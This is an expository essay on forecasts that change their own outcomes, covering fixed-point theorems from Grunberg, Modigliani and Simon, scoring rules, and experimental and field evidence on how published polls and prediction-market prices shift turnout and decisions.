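# Forecasts of policy consequences that change what they predict

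## How a forecast can change its own outcome

A performative forecast is one whose publication affects the outcome it predicts. Forecasts about people are often performative because people read them and act on them. For example, depositors who hear that a bank will fail withdraw their money, and drivers who hear that a road is clear fill it. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have argued since the 1920s about whether anyone can make correct forecasts when the forecasts affect the outcome. Since 2020, machine learning researchers have studied the same problem in models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. Policy forecasts are especially likely to affect their own outcomes because the people who commission them usually decide on the policy, and the people who will live under the policy can often read the forecasts too.

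### A city council and a congestion charge

In an invented example, a city council is considering a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. The councillors are confident that it would reduce traffic but doubt that it would last, since the next council could scrap it. So an analyst estimates p, the probability that the charge, if the council adopts it, will still be in force two years later.

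The analyst's forecast p is private until someone who could act on it, such as a councillor or a driver, sees it. After that it is public, so a confidential memo to the council counts as a public forecast even if no newspaper prints it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this distinction to a 1954 paper by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. They write the dependence of the outcome on the published forecast as a response function, R. Here, R(p) is the probability that the charge survives two years when the analyst has published p.

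Suppose that with no published forecast the charge would survive with probability 0.5. Suppose also that a confident forecast discourages the charge's opponents, who stop paying for a repeal campaign they expect to lose, so that R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. If the analyst publishes her private figure of 0.5, the true probability becomes 0.55 and she is slightly wrong. If she publishes 0.8, it becomes 0.7. If she publishes 0.6, it becomes 0.6, and her forecast is still correct after everyone has read it. A forecast with that property, R(p) = p, is a fixed point. (Every continuous R on this scale has at least one.)

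A forecast is self-fulfilling when publishing it moves the outcome towards it, and self-defeating when publishing it moves the outcome away. Neither term means the same as "fixed point". The forecast of 0.8 was self-fulfilling because it raised the charge's chances from 0.5 to 0.7, but it was still wrong. The forecast of 0.5 was, strictly, mildly self-defeating, because it was right before she published it and publication moved the outcome away from it.

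In another city, a confident forecast might instead make the charge's supporters complacent, so that R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. Publishing 0.8 would then lower the charge's chance of survival to 0.32, and publishing 0.2 would raise it to 0.68. The only accurate forecast the analyst can publish is 0.5, so there is a fixed point even when forecasts push the outcome in the opposite direction.

The analyst's p is a conditional forecast because it assumes the council chooses one option. A full set would also give the chance that the city has a charge in two years if the council votes no today. A marginal forecast combines the two, weighting each by how likely the council is to choose that option. If the council has a 0.4 chance of adopting the charge, p is 0.6, and a rejected charge is not revived within the two years, then the marginal probability of a charge in force in two years is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.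 A councillor who reads "24%" cannot tell whether the figure is low because the charge would fail in practice or because her colleagues are about to vote it down, and the figure partly reflects a forecast of her own vote.

One standard for judging forecasters is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give probability p happen in a share p of cases. If the analyst gives 0.7 to forty schemes in forty cities, 28 of the schemes should survive. A forecaster can pass this test by giving every scheme the national survival rate, but this tells a council nothing specific about its own scheme.

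Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to be paid the most when they report the probability they believe, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. The best-known example uses the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). The payment falls as the score rises. Suppose the analyst believes the charge will survive with probability 0.6. If she reports 0.6, she scores 0.16 when it survives and 0.36 when it does not, so her average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she reports 0.8, her average is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. For any report q, the average is 0.24 + (q − 0.6)², which is smallest when q is 0.6, the probability she believes. But this calculation assumes the probability stays at 0.6 whatever she reports. In either of the cities above, the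 probability would shift with every figure she published, so an honest report would no longer be guaranteed to earn her the most.

### Choice, behaviour and judgement

A forecast can reach its outcome by three routes, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

A forecast can change which option people choose, as when a councillor reads a forecast of 0.2 and votes no. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital cases in which a forecast affects the outcome by changing the care that staff choose. In the first, the forecast helps to cause the outcome it predicts. A model rates a patient as very likely to die, the clinicians replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies. In the second, the forecast helps to prevent that outcome. A model rates a patient as likely to return to hospital soon after discharge, the staff arrange preventive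 follow-up, and the patient stays out. The paper's example of a bank loan works through a choice too. The bank's model marks an applicant as a likely defaulter, the bank charges her a high interest rate, and the extra burden tips her into default. Because the bank is the one reacting to the score, this can happen even if she never hears of it. The natural remedy is to forecast each option separately. If the bank had one default probability for the low rate and another for the high rate, it could see how its own pricing affects the risk of default.

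The behaviour channel works differently, because the option stays fixed. Suppose the council has adopted the charge. Residents who expect it to last buy bicycles or change their working hours, and firms reorganise their deliveries, so after two years repeal looks disruptive. Residents who expect repeal wait it out and keep campaigning. Conditional forecasts don't help, because the analyst's p was already conditional on adoption and still changes with publication. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that traffic services have the same problem: when they announce that a route is quiet, drivers switch to it. The forecaster needs an estimate of R so that she can look for a forecast that stays accurate after people read it. Failing that, she can keep the forecast from the people whose reaction matters, but this has obvious drawbacks in a democracy.

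The judgement channel changes how people rate the result. Say the council's forecast also predicted a 20% fall in traffic, and traffic falls by 12%. Residents who remember the forecast call the charge a failure, while those who never heard a number might be pleased with their quieter street. The traffic is the same for both groups, but their verdict affects p, since disappointed voters are more likely to vote for repeal. A forecast can also change what people care about. Someone who reads a vivid account of life with fewer cars may start to mind noise that she had ignored for years. Neither fixed points nor conditional forecasts solve this problem, because an analyst could be exactly right about the traffic under each option and still have shifted what people count as a good result. To keep the forecast from affecting that standard, the council might write down what result it would count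 as success before it sees any forecast, or ask for the verdict of people who never saw the forecast.

### From Morgenstern to Buck

As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, many of Oskar Morgenstern's contemporaries hoped to use the new statistics of the 1920s to chart the course of the economy. Morgenstern, the economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that this was futile. He held that any economic forecast published with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the outcome, which necessarily invalidated the forecast. He thought this difficulty applied to predictions about the social world in general, but not to forecasts of natural events.

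Morgenstern is right that a forecast can change the outcome, but it does not follow that the forecast will be false. In the first city above, publishing a forecast of 0.6 raises the charge's chances from 0.5 to 0.6, so the forecast is correct. His argument does show that a forecaster cannot simply publish the figure that would have been correct if kept private.

Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, in which publication makes a forecast come true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton 1948) tells a parable about the Last National Bank, which is solvent in 1932 but fails by the end of the week because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money. By contrast, Merton remarked, predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. His main subject was race, and he gave the example of white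 trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and out of work after the First World War, then took jobs with strikebound employers, which the unionists cited as proof. Merton pointed out that strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted them. He mentioned the "suicidal prophecy", a forecast that makes itself false, only in a footnote.

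The idea then gained other names, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2009) lists several. In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper called it "the Oedipus effect", after the king whose attempts to escape an oracle's prophecy made it come true. Popper's term is broader than Merton's and covers prophecies that fail as well as those that succeed. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) quotes his definition, "the influence of the prediction on the predicted event", which Popper extended to the influence of any information on the situation it refers to.

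In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck tried to say exactly which predictions are of this kind, and called them reflexive. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, reproduces his stock example. An agricultural economist foresees a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price, the growers believe him and put their land to other uses, and the glut never comes. Buck set four conditions:

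- The prediction would have had a different truth value if its publication status had been different.
- Its actual publication status was causally necessary for the people involved to hold the beliefs that mattered.
- They believed it and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
- Something about the publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

Adolf Grünbaum, Buck's main interlocutor, thought the last condition perceptive. In *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963), he agreed that people who call a prediction reflexive are tacitly comparing normal conditions with disturbed ones. But the condition seems a poor fit for policy forecasts, because a central bank that publishes a forecast every quarter, with effects that everyone expects, would arguably make no reflexive predictions.

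### What "self-fulfilling" means

Writers define "self-fulfilling" differently. Merton's definition requires a belief that is false at the outset and becomes true because people act on it. Philosophers after Buck still required publication to change a prediction from false to true, and Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, showed how few predictions meet that condition. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. An analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and eighteen people who had not meant to vote turn out for him. Jones's chance of winning rises from under 0.1% to over 99.9%. Publication did not guarantee a Jones win, because all ten coins could still favour Smith, so the prediction was not self-fulfilling on the older definition. Kopec therefore added a weaker sense, in which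 publication need only raise the probability of the predicted event.

Lowe found a case that this definition misses too. In 1981, psychologists asked people to contribute to a common fund. A strong version of economic theory predicts that people will contribute nothing. Most groups gave between 40 and 60% of what they had, while economics graduate students gave about 20%. Whether economics had taught the students to be selfish or had attracted selfish people is still disputed. Lowe supposes that hearing the prediction lowered their contributions from 50 to 20%. The prediction of zero would still be false and hardly any likelier to come true, but it would have moved behaviour much closer to what it predicted.

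The definition used for the congestion charge covers both cases, because it requires only that the outcome, or its probability, end up nearer to the forecast than it would have been had the forecast stayed private. The forecast need not have been false at first or become true in the end, and the influence can work in any way. Harel would count only cases in which people react to a belief in what was predicted. He gives the example of a scholar who predicts how many papers will appear in a certain class of journal. If the total would otherwise be one short, the scholar can make the prediction true by publishing it in one of those journals, even if nobody believes it. Excluding such cases is reasonable in a theory of how people respond to science, but it makes little difference to policy.

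### A forecast that was wrong and a warning that worked

Suppose the analyst publishes a probability of 0.2 that the charge will last two years. Alarmed, the council adds bus routes and exempts night-shift workers before adopting the charge, which is still in place two years later. Her Brier score is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, which is poor. She may have misread the city, or she may have been right about the charge as first drafted and the council avoided the failure because of her forecast. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, von Mises allowed that a forecast can prove mistaken because it led people to prevent what it predicted. Fybish and Susnjak note that some forecasts are made for that purpose, as when a doctor estimates a patient's risk of a disease in order to prevent it.

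A failed forecast may have been wrong from the start, or it may have led people to prevent what it predicted. The outcome alone cannot show which, because the answer depends on what would have happened had the forecast stayed private. Anyone whose forecast fails can say the warning worked, so the claim needs evidence. At a minimum, somebody must have acted differently after reading the forecast, and the change must have been large enough to matter. Buck's growers, for instance, did take land out of wheat. Harel also proposes checking what the same theory predicted before anyone was reacting to it. If those earlier predictions failed too, the theory is probably bad. He prefers this check to asking what would have happened without publication, which he says scientists cannot verify. That seems too strong, because an experimenter can show a forecast to a random half of a group, withhold it from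 the rest, and measure the difference that publication makes. A comparison of earlier and later predictions, by contrast, also picks up everything else that changed in between.

A forecast that comes true may also have changed its own outcome, though people are less likely to suspect it. If a hospital withdraws treatment from patients with a poor prognosis, its prognoses will seem accurate even if some of those patients would have recovered with treatment. Merton called this a "reign of error" because the forecaster can cite what happened as proof of having been right.

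Kopec measured the strength of such proof with the likelihood ratio: the probability of the observed event if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. When publication alone guarantees the event, the ratio is 1 and the event is no evidence for the theory. When publication only changes the event's probability, it can raise or lower the ratio. In Kopec's example, three voters each choose between X and Y by tossing a coin, and the theory is that the first will choose X. An unpublished prediction that X will win comes true with probability 3/4 if the theory is true and 1/4 if it is false, so the ratio is 3. If hearing the prediction makes the second voter choose X, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and the ratio drops to 2. Other reactions from the same voters can raise it to 4 or lower it to 3/4, and a ratio below 1 means that a win for X counts against the theory.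 So an analyst who announces that a charge will survive, and sees it survive, cannot say how strongly this supports her method until she has some idea of how her announcement affected the outcome.

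## Whether a published forecast can still come true

In both of the invented cities, one forecast stayed accurate after everyone had read it. Two papers from 1954 proved that such a forecast exists whenever the response function R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published figure never makes the outcome jump. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) analyzes the market for a commodity whose suppliers plan around the price they expect, so a price forecast changes the price. The other paper, by the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, is about elections.

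### The theorem of 1954

Simon considered two ways a forecast can move votes. In a bandwagon effect, voters shift towards the candidate the forecast puts ahead, and in an underdog effect, they shift towards the one it puts behind. Suppose a candidate would win 54% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and let R(p) be her share when a pollster publishes p. If a bandwagon effect adds a fifth of a point to her share for every point the forecast is above 50%, then R(p) = 0.54 + 0.2(p − 0.5). If the pollster publishes 54%, she wins 54.8%, but if the pollster publishes 55%, the forecast is exactly right. With an underdog effect of the same size, the correct figure to publish is 53.3%.

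The proof covers every continuous R on the scale from 0 to 1. It uses the gap R(p) − p between the outcome and the published figure. At p = 0 the gap is R(0), which cannot be negative because no probability or vote share is below 0. At p = 1 it is R(1) − 1, which cannot be positive because none is above 1. Since the gap is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that it equals zero for some p, and there R(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's argument as a drawing exercise. In a square with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, the diagonal marks where the two are equal. A pencil that moves from the left edge to the right edge without leaving the square or lifting off the paper must touch the diagonal.

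With more than two possible outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The analyst might give separate probabilities that the council keeps the charge intact, amends it or repeals it. R turns each published list into the true probabilities that result from publishing it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that if R is continuous, it leaves at least one list unchanged. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the theorem in this general form.

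Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events arise even when the forecast is kept private. If a forecaster understands the system well enough, publishing the forecast is no further obstacle in principle.

### Revising a forecast until it is right

The older belief that public forecasts must fail rested on an infinite regress. The forecaster adjusts the published figure to allow for people's reaction, but people then react to the adjusted figure, which calls for another adjustment, and so on. Whether this regress is harmful depends on how strongly people react.

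In a third city, confident forecasts make supporters complacent, as in the second. The charge would survive with probability 0.7 if nobody published a forecast, and publishing a forecast p changes that probability to R(p) = 0.7 − 0.5p. The analyst publishes her private forecast of 0.70, and the true probability falls to 0.35. She reissues the forecast as 0.35, the supporters become alarmed, and the probability rises to 0.525. Publishing 0.525 gives 0.438, publishing 0.438 gives 0.481, and the figures converge on the fixed point, 0.467. Each revision lands on the other side of the fixed point and half as far away, because the slope of R is −0.5.

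If the supporters react more strongly, the same procedure fails. Let R(p) = 1 − 1.2p, with negative values replaced by 0. An analyst who starts at 0.5 finds the probability is 0.4. When she publishes 0.4, it becomes 0.52, and the next figures are 0.376, 0.549 and 0.341. Each is 1.2 times as far from the fixed point, 0.455, as the one before. The thirteenth revision reaches 0, and from then on the figure alternates between 1 and 0. An analyst who had published 0.455 at the outset would still have been right.

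Buck missed this distinction. He thought a public forecast could be correct only if the sequence of revised forecasts converged. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that this was a tempting mistake about their theorem, which involves no sequence. A forecaster who knows R can solve p = 1 − 1.2p on paper and publish the answer once.

Revision matters more to a forecaster who does not know R and must learn from her errors. If the slope of R stays between −1 and 1, with some margin, repeated revision always converges. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that there is then only one fixed point, by Banach's fixed-point theorem. Where R is steeper, it sometimes helps to move only halfway towards each result. In the city with slope −1.2, this takes her from 0.5 to 0.45 and then to 0.455, which is correct to three decimal places.

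### When the response jumps

If R is not continuous, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a deliberately simple example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster publishes the probability that there will be many cases. The government imposes social distancing only if that probability exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents the wave. So any forecast above one half leads to few cases, and any forecast of one half or less leads to many. R drops from 1 to 0 at the threshold without crossing the diagonal. The forecaster's smallest possible error is 0.5, which occurs when she publishes exactly 0.5, the government does nothing and the wave comes. Harel also concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in some cases.

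The main dispute is over how often real reactions jump. The astronomer John Barrow, in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, objected that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete systems such as choices. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the theorem has survived several attacks on its logic and mathematics. It also cites Henshel's *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem* (1995) for the view that continuous reactions are socially unrealistic, so the theorem rarely applies.

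Barrow's objection is weak for large electorates. Each voter makes an all-or-nothing choice, but if 100,000 voters each change their minds at a slightly different published figure, the vote share moves in steps of 0.001 of a percentage point. Some forecast is then correct to within one step, which is more precise than any pollster needs. The objection is much stronger for policy forecasts, because a single minister or council can settle the outcome, and one decision may move R most of the way from 1 to 0.

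Uncertainty about the decision-maker can restore continuity, but small errors in the published figure may then lead to larger ones. Suppose the government in the pandemic example has no sharp threshold, and its chance of acting rises steadily from 0 when the forecast is 0.4 to 1 when it is 0.6. Between those figures R(p) = 3 − 5p, and there is a fixed point at 0.5. If a forecaster publishes 0.52 instead, the true probability falls to 0.4, so a forecast 0.02 above the fixed point is wrong by 0.12. If the government instead has a sharp threshold that the forecaster doesn't know, 0.5 may be correct given what she knows, but an official who knows the threshold can see that it will be wrong.

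Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes the need to assume continuity by letting the forecaster choose her figure partly at random and requiring only that she be calibrated.

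### More than one correct forecast

Where a correct forecast does exist, there may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is then

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The second term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of those forecasts is correct once the newspaper publishes it. For the same bank on the same day, the chance of a run is 10% if the newspaper publishes 0.1, because most readers stay calm, and 90% if it publishes 0.9.

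Suppose a newspaper keeps correcting its forecast in the light of results. If it starts near 0.1 or 0.9, its revisions return to that forecast, because the slope of R is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, both below 1. Revisions that start near 0.6 move away from it, because the slope there is 1.225, which is above 1. A newspaper that starts at 0.5 would next publish 0.476 and drift down to 0.1, while one that starts at 0.7 would next publish 0.718 and drift up to 0.9. The newspaper would therefore almost never settle at 0.6, although that forecast is as accurate as the other two.

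Several fixed points can occur only if forecasts are self-fulfilling over some range. If R never rises, or always rises more slowly than p, then R(p) − p falls as p grows and can equal zero only once. There is therefore at most one correct forecast for a city whose residents always counteract the forecast, but there may be several for a bank whose depositors copy one another.

Accuracy is also a poor guide in the bank example because any probability the newspaper published would turn out roughly right. The gap between R(p) and p is largest at p = 0, where it is 0.081. An editor who published 0.3 would find that the true figure was 0.246 and might reasonably think the AI had done well. Depositors clearly have reason to prefer the calm fixed point, but the theorem only guarantees that at least one fixed point exists.

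### What the forecaster has to know

Perdomo observes that the 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists but did not address how to find it efficiently. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) argues that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster can work out the correct figure only if she knows every equation of the market, including the one that describes how far suppliers will believe her. Each degree of belief has its own correct forecast, and Palacio-Vera concludes that forecasters may never learn the correct figure, even though it exists.

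This is a serious objection, because a public forecast requires more knowledge than a private one. To forecast privately, the analyst in the third city needs to know only the charge's chance when nobody hears from her, which is 0.7. To forecast publicly, she also needs to know how each figure she might publish would change that chance. Suppose she believes that R(p) = 0.7 − 0.5p and publishes 0.467, but only half of the supporters pay attention, so the true rule is R(p) = 0.7 − 0.25p. The correct figure was 0.56, and the charge's actual chance is now 0.583, which is 0.117 higher than she forecast.

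Even so, her imperfect correction was better than none. If she had published her private figure of 0.70, the chance would have been 0.525 and she would have missed by 0.175. But if nobody had been listening, 0.70 would have been exactly right and 0.467 would have missed by 0.233. The correction reduces her error only if each published point lowers the charge's chance by more than a fifth of a point. An analyst therefore needs a rough measurement of her influence before she adjusts for it, because overestimating it can lead to a larger error than ignoring it.

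*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (*Inquiry*, 1982) raises a more basic doubt, arguing that Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem is misplaced and that the real burden of his proof is "protosociological" rather than mathematical. It also rejects the habit of treating people's reactions to social knowledge as a marginal irregularity. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point if R is continuous, but it can't show that a city reacts to forecasts by any settled rule, let alone a continuous one. If residents react to 0.6 differently next year than they did this year, because of who published it or what happened last time, there is no single R to solve.

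### People who learn from the errors

A missed forecast may change how people react to the next one. In the third city, if half the people who believed the analyst stopped believing her after a miss, the correct figure would move from 0.467 to 0.56 just as her forecasts were getting closer to 0.467.

Palacio-Vera describes an early attempt to add time to the theory. In 1964 Rothschild put Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster into the cobweb model of farm prices, in which farmers choose their crops before they know the price they will get, and prices swing from season to season. If the forecast is perfect and the market meets certain stability conditions, the price settles at its equilibrium. If the forecast is imperfect, the price never reaches equilibrium, whether farmers believe the forecast fully or only in part.

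Palacio-Vera's own model is more favorable to forecasting because people in it correct their expectations. Each person chooses between two actions based on how many others they expect to choose each. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy route, and "trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. After each round, everyone shifts their expectation toward what happened by a fraction α of the error. They correct the whole error when α = 1 and half of it when α = 0.5.

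When everyone is a hermit and α = 1, a disturbance sets off endless swings because the whole crowd overreacts together. When α is below 1, the swings shrink and behaviour settles at a level that depends on people's incentives, not on their initial expectations. A public forecast of that level eventually comes true even if people only partly believe it, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how much they trust her. The result also holds for a mixture of hermits and trackers. This answers part of the objection about knowledge, but the forecast may be wrong for several rounds before it is right. Those early errors are acceptable in a forecast of daily traffic on a road, but the result is much less helpful for forecasting whether a congestion charge will survive two years, because the city will observe that outcome only once.

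A crowd made up entirely of trackers has no such resting level, since any level can sustain itself if enough people expect it. A private forecast is generally impossible because these expectations can shift abruptly, but a public forecast that everyone fully believes makes itself true. When people only partly believe the forecast, a private forecast can be correct while the public one is false. Palacio-Vera imagines a forecaster who announces that 7/8 of people will cooperate, knowing that the actual share will be half of whatever she announces. Her private forecast of 7/16 is then correct and her public one is false. He concludes that no correct public forecast is possible in this case, which is slightly too strong, because an announcement that nobody will cooperate would come true, as the 1954 theorem implies.

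## How voters and markets respond to published forecasts

To publish a correct figure, a forecaster needs to know the slope of R, which is how far the outcome moves for each point added to the forecast. Elections are a good place to measure this slope because millions of people see the same forecast and then make a simple choice that officials count. Most of the evidence is about turnout, since people who think a race is settled have less reason to vote.

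Political scientists often model the decision to vote with an inequality that William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published in 1968. A person votes if P × B + D > C, where P is her perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit to her if her side wins, D is her sense of civic duty, and C is the time and trouble of voting. A forecast that makes the result look certain lowers P.

### Two ways to report the same polls

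A forecaster can report the share of the vote she expects a candidate to get, or the candidate's chance of winning. The chance of winning is usually much further from 50%. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) cite the *Economist*'s model, which in September 2020 gave Joe Biden 54% of the two-party vote and an 87% chance of becoming president. They calculate that if his expected share had been half a percentage point lower, his chance would have been about 82%.

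Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested whether a forecast's format changes what people believe. They asked 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel to read about an invented Senate race in which candidate A shared their views. They randomly showed each person A's projected vote share (between 45 and 55%), A's chance of winning (between 13 and 87%), or both. People who saw the chance of winning were more certain who would win than people who saw the vote share, by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 (standard error about 0.01). They also expected a bigger victory. When A's projected share was 55%, people who saw that figure expected A to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw the corresponding 87% chance expected 64.6% (95% confidence interval 63.0 to 66.2). Some people confused the two quantities, since 8.6% of those who saw only a chance of winning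 gave almost exactly that number as the vote share.

The hosts of a podcast from FiveThirtyEight, a website that publishes election forecasts, objected that people in the experiment were underconfident. People who read that A had an 87% chance of winning put the chance at 69.9% on average, and people who read the equivalent vote share put it at 59.6%. Both estimates were too low, but the win probability brought people closer to the truth. In his reply, *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"* (2018), Messing agreed that win probabilities convey a candidate's chances slightly more accurately, but said that the paper's claim was about confusion. The slope of R depends on how the two groups compare with each other, rather than with the true chance. The same race looked more settled to people who saw a win probability, which could change what they do even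 if their beliefs became more accurate.

The hosts also asked how a 55% share with a margin of error of two points could amount to an 87% chance, and this objection is stronger than the reply made it seem. In the calculation that Messing published, twenty simulated polls average 55%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between polls. He divides this standard deviation by the square root of 20 when calculating the margin of error, but not when calculating the chance of winning. If the full margin of error were two points, 55% would be five standard errors above a tie and A would be practically certain to win. The two formats therefore did not give quite the same information. The main finding probably still holds, because showing or hiding the margin of error made no difference to people's answers, and a win probability consistent with that margin would have been even higher than 87%.

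### A game in which voting costs money

Around 93% of people in the first experiment said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Because people can say this without giving anything up, Westwood and colleagues built a game in which voting cost money. They recruited 1,171 people from an online panel to play five rounds each, starting with $15. In each round, players belonged to one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote, which they were told would raise their team's chance of winning. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw a projected vote share and a win probability, which the researchers had chosen at random but presented as the results of a poll of the players.

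Voting fell by 1.7 percentage points for every ten points by which the win probability moved away from 50%. The drop was 3.4 points at a win probability of 70% (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1) and 6.9 points at 90% (3.6 to 10.2). The projected vote share had no detectable effect, but this is only weak evidence that it had none. The estimated drop for each ten points of vote share was 1.3 points, not much smaller than for win probability, and the estimate was imprecise because the shares in the game ranged only from 40 to 60%.

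But vote shares in real elections also stay in a narrow range, so the choice of format could still matter. Suppose Biden's expected share had fallen by half a point, as in the example from Gelman and colleagues. A change that small is well within the usual error of polls. By the game's estimates, publishing it as a win probability would raise turnout by about one point, while publishing it as a vote share would raise turnout by less than a tenth of a point.

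The players did not decide whether to vote by calculating whether it was worth the money. Winning paid $4 more than losing, so a player who cared only about her earnings should have paid to vote only if she had more than a one-in-four chance of deciding the result. But in a follow-up with 238 people, changing the stated group size from about 32 to about 512 made no difference. The researchers conclude that people have a rough sense of whether their vote could matter and are less likely to vote when the result looks settled.

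Gelman and colleagues argue that voting is difficult to study this way because it is more an act of civic engagement than an individual choice, while economic and medical decisions have clearer gains and losses. The game puts dollar values on B and C in the inequality but leaves out most of D. Someone who votes out of duty will vote even when P is close to zero, so the game may well overstate how much a forecast would change turnout in a real election.

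### Exit polls and messages about close races

Some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from mainland France had made the national result public. A change in the law ended this, which let researchers compare turnout with and without the information. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) estimates that knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. Extending the game's slope to a forecast of 100% gives a drop of 8.5 points. The two figures may be close partly by luck, but they suggest that the game's effect is not unrealistically large for a race that voters think is over.

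A later French case gave a smaller estimate. French law forbids French media to release exit polls before polling stations close, but Belgian and Swiss media release them anyway and attract many French readers. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* compares turnout at different times of day, in both rounds and in earlier elections, and finds that turnout fell by 3 to 4 percentage points after the release of exit polls in the second round. One would expect a smaller effect, since many people had already voted and others never saw the foreign reports.

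Field experiments in the United States found little evidence that polls affect turnout. Before the 2010 elections, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (*One in a Million*, 2020) showed people polls that indicated either a close race or a less close one. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was but did not change their turnout. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for state governors also found little relationship between the polls people received and whether they voted. The researchers caution that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how much their messages changed people's beliefs.

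Other experiments have found that messages about closeness raise turnout. Biggers, Hendry and Huber report this result in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* (2024). They criticise some earlier experiments for comparing a message about closeness with an entirely different appeal to vote, because any difference in turnout might come from the wording. Westwood and colleagues also note that telephone calls had earlier raised turnout among the people they reached, while postcards had not. Nobody can check whether a person read a postcard, so unread postcards may explain some of the null results. They do not explain why people in the 2010 experiment changed their beliefs and then voted at the same rate.

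People may respond to a forecast only when it makes the race look decided, which would reconcile the French and American results. An exit poll nearly does that. Participants in the American experiments learned how close a race looked, and even afterwards they overestimated the chance of a very close result. If this explanation is right, R is nearly flat for moderate forecasts and becomes steep only near 0 and 1. The game does not clearly support it, since a win probability of 70% was enough to reduce voting, but the players had no sense of duty to keep them voting.

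### Prices in prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens. People commonly read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in the preprint *Price as Focal Point* that such prices can coordinate behaviour as well as predict it. Many donors may privately doubt that a candidate can win but keep giving because they don't know how many others share the doubt. A well-known price puts that doubt into a single number, and each donor knows that the others have seen it. The price then becomes a focal point, game theorist Thomas Schelling's term for something people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Nechepurenko expects donors, party officials and journalists to respond much more than ordinary voters do.

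Nechepurenko's clearest political example is Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. On Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange, the implied chance that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% before his debate with Donald Trump to about 50% the next day. Nechepurenko argues that donors and officials then reacted to this number as well as to the debate. That is plausible, but they had also read the polls and talked to one another, so the episode cannot show how much the price influenced them.

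The evidence from finance, which he considers the strongest, has the same problem. CME FedWatch, which publishes market-implied chances of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, put the chance of a rate cut in June 2024 at roughly 50% before an inflation report that April. The report showed higher inflation than expected, and the figure fell to 19.4% in a day. Traders and firms used the new figure to revise their plans, but they would surely have revised them after the inflation report anyway.

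Nechepurenko writes the effect of a price on an outcome as ∂O/∂p, the change in the outcome for each unit change in the price, which is the slope of R. He acknowledges that estimating it requires either an event that moves prices without changing anything else or a statistical method that the existing literature does not yet offer, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

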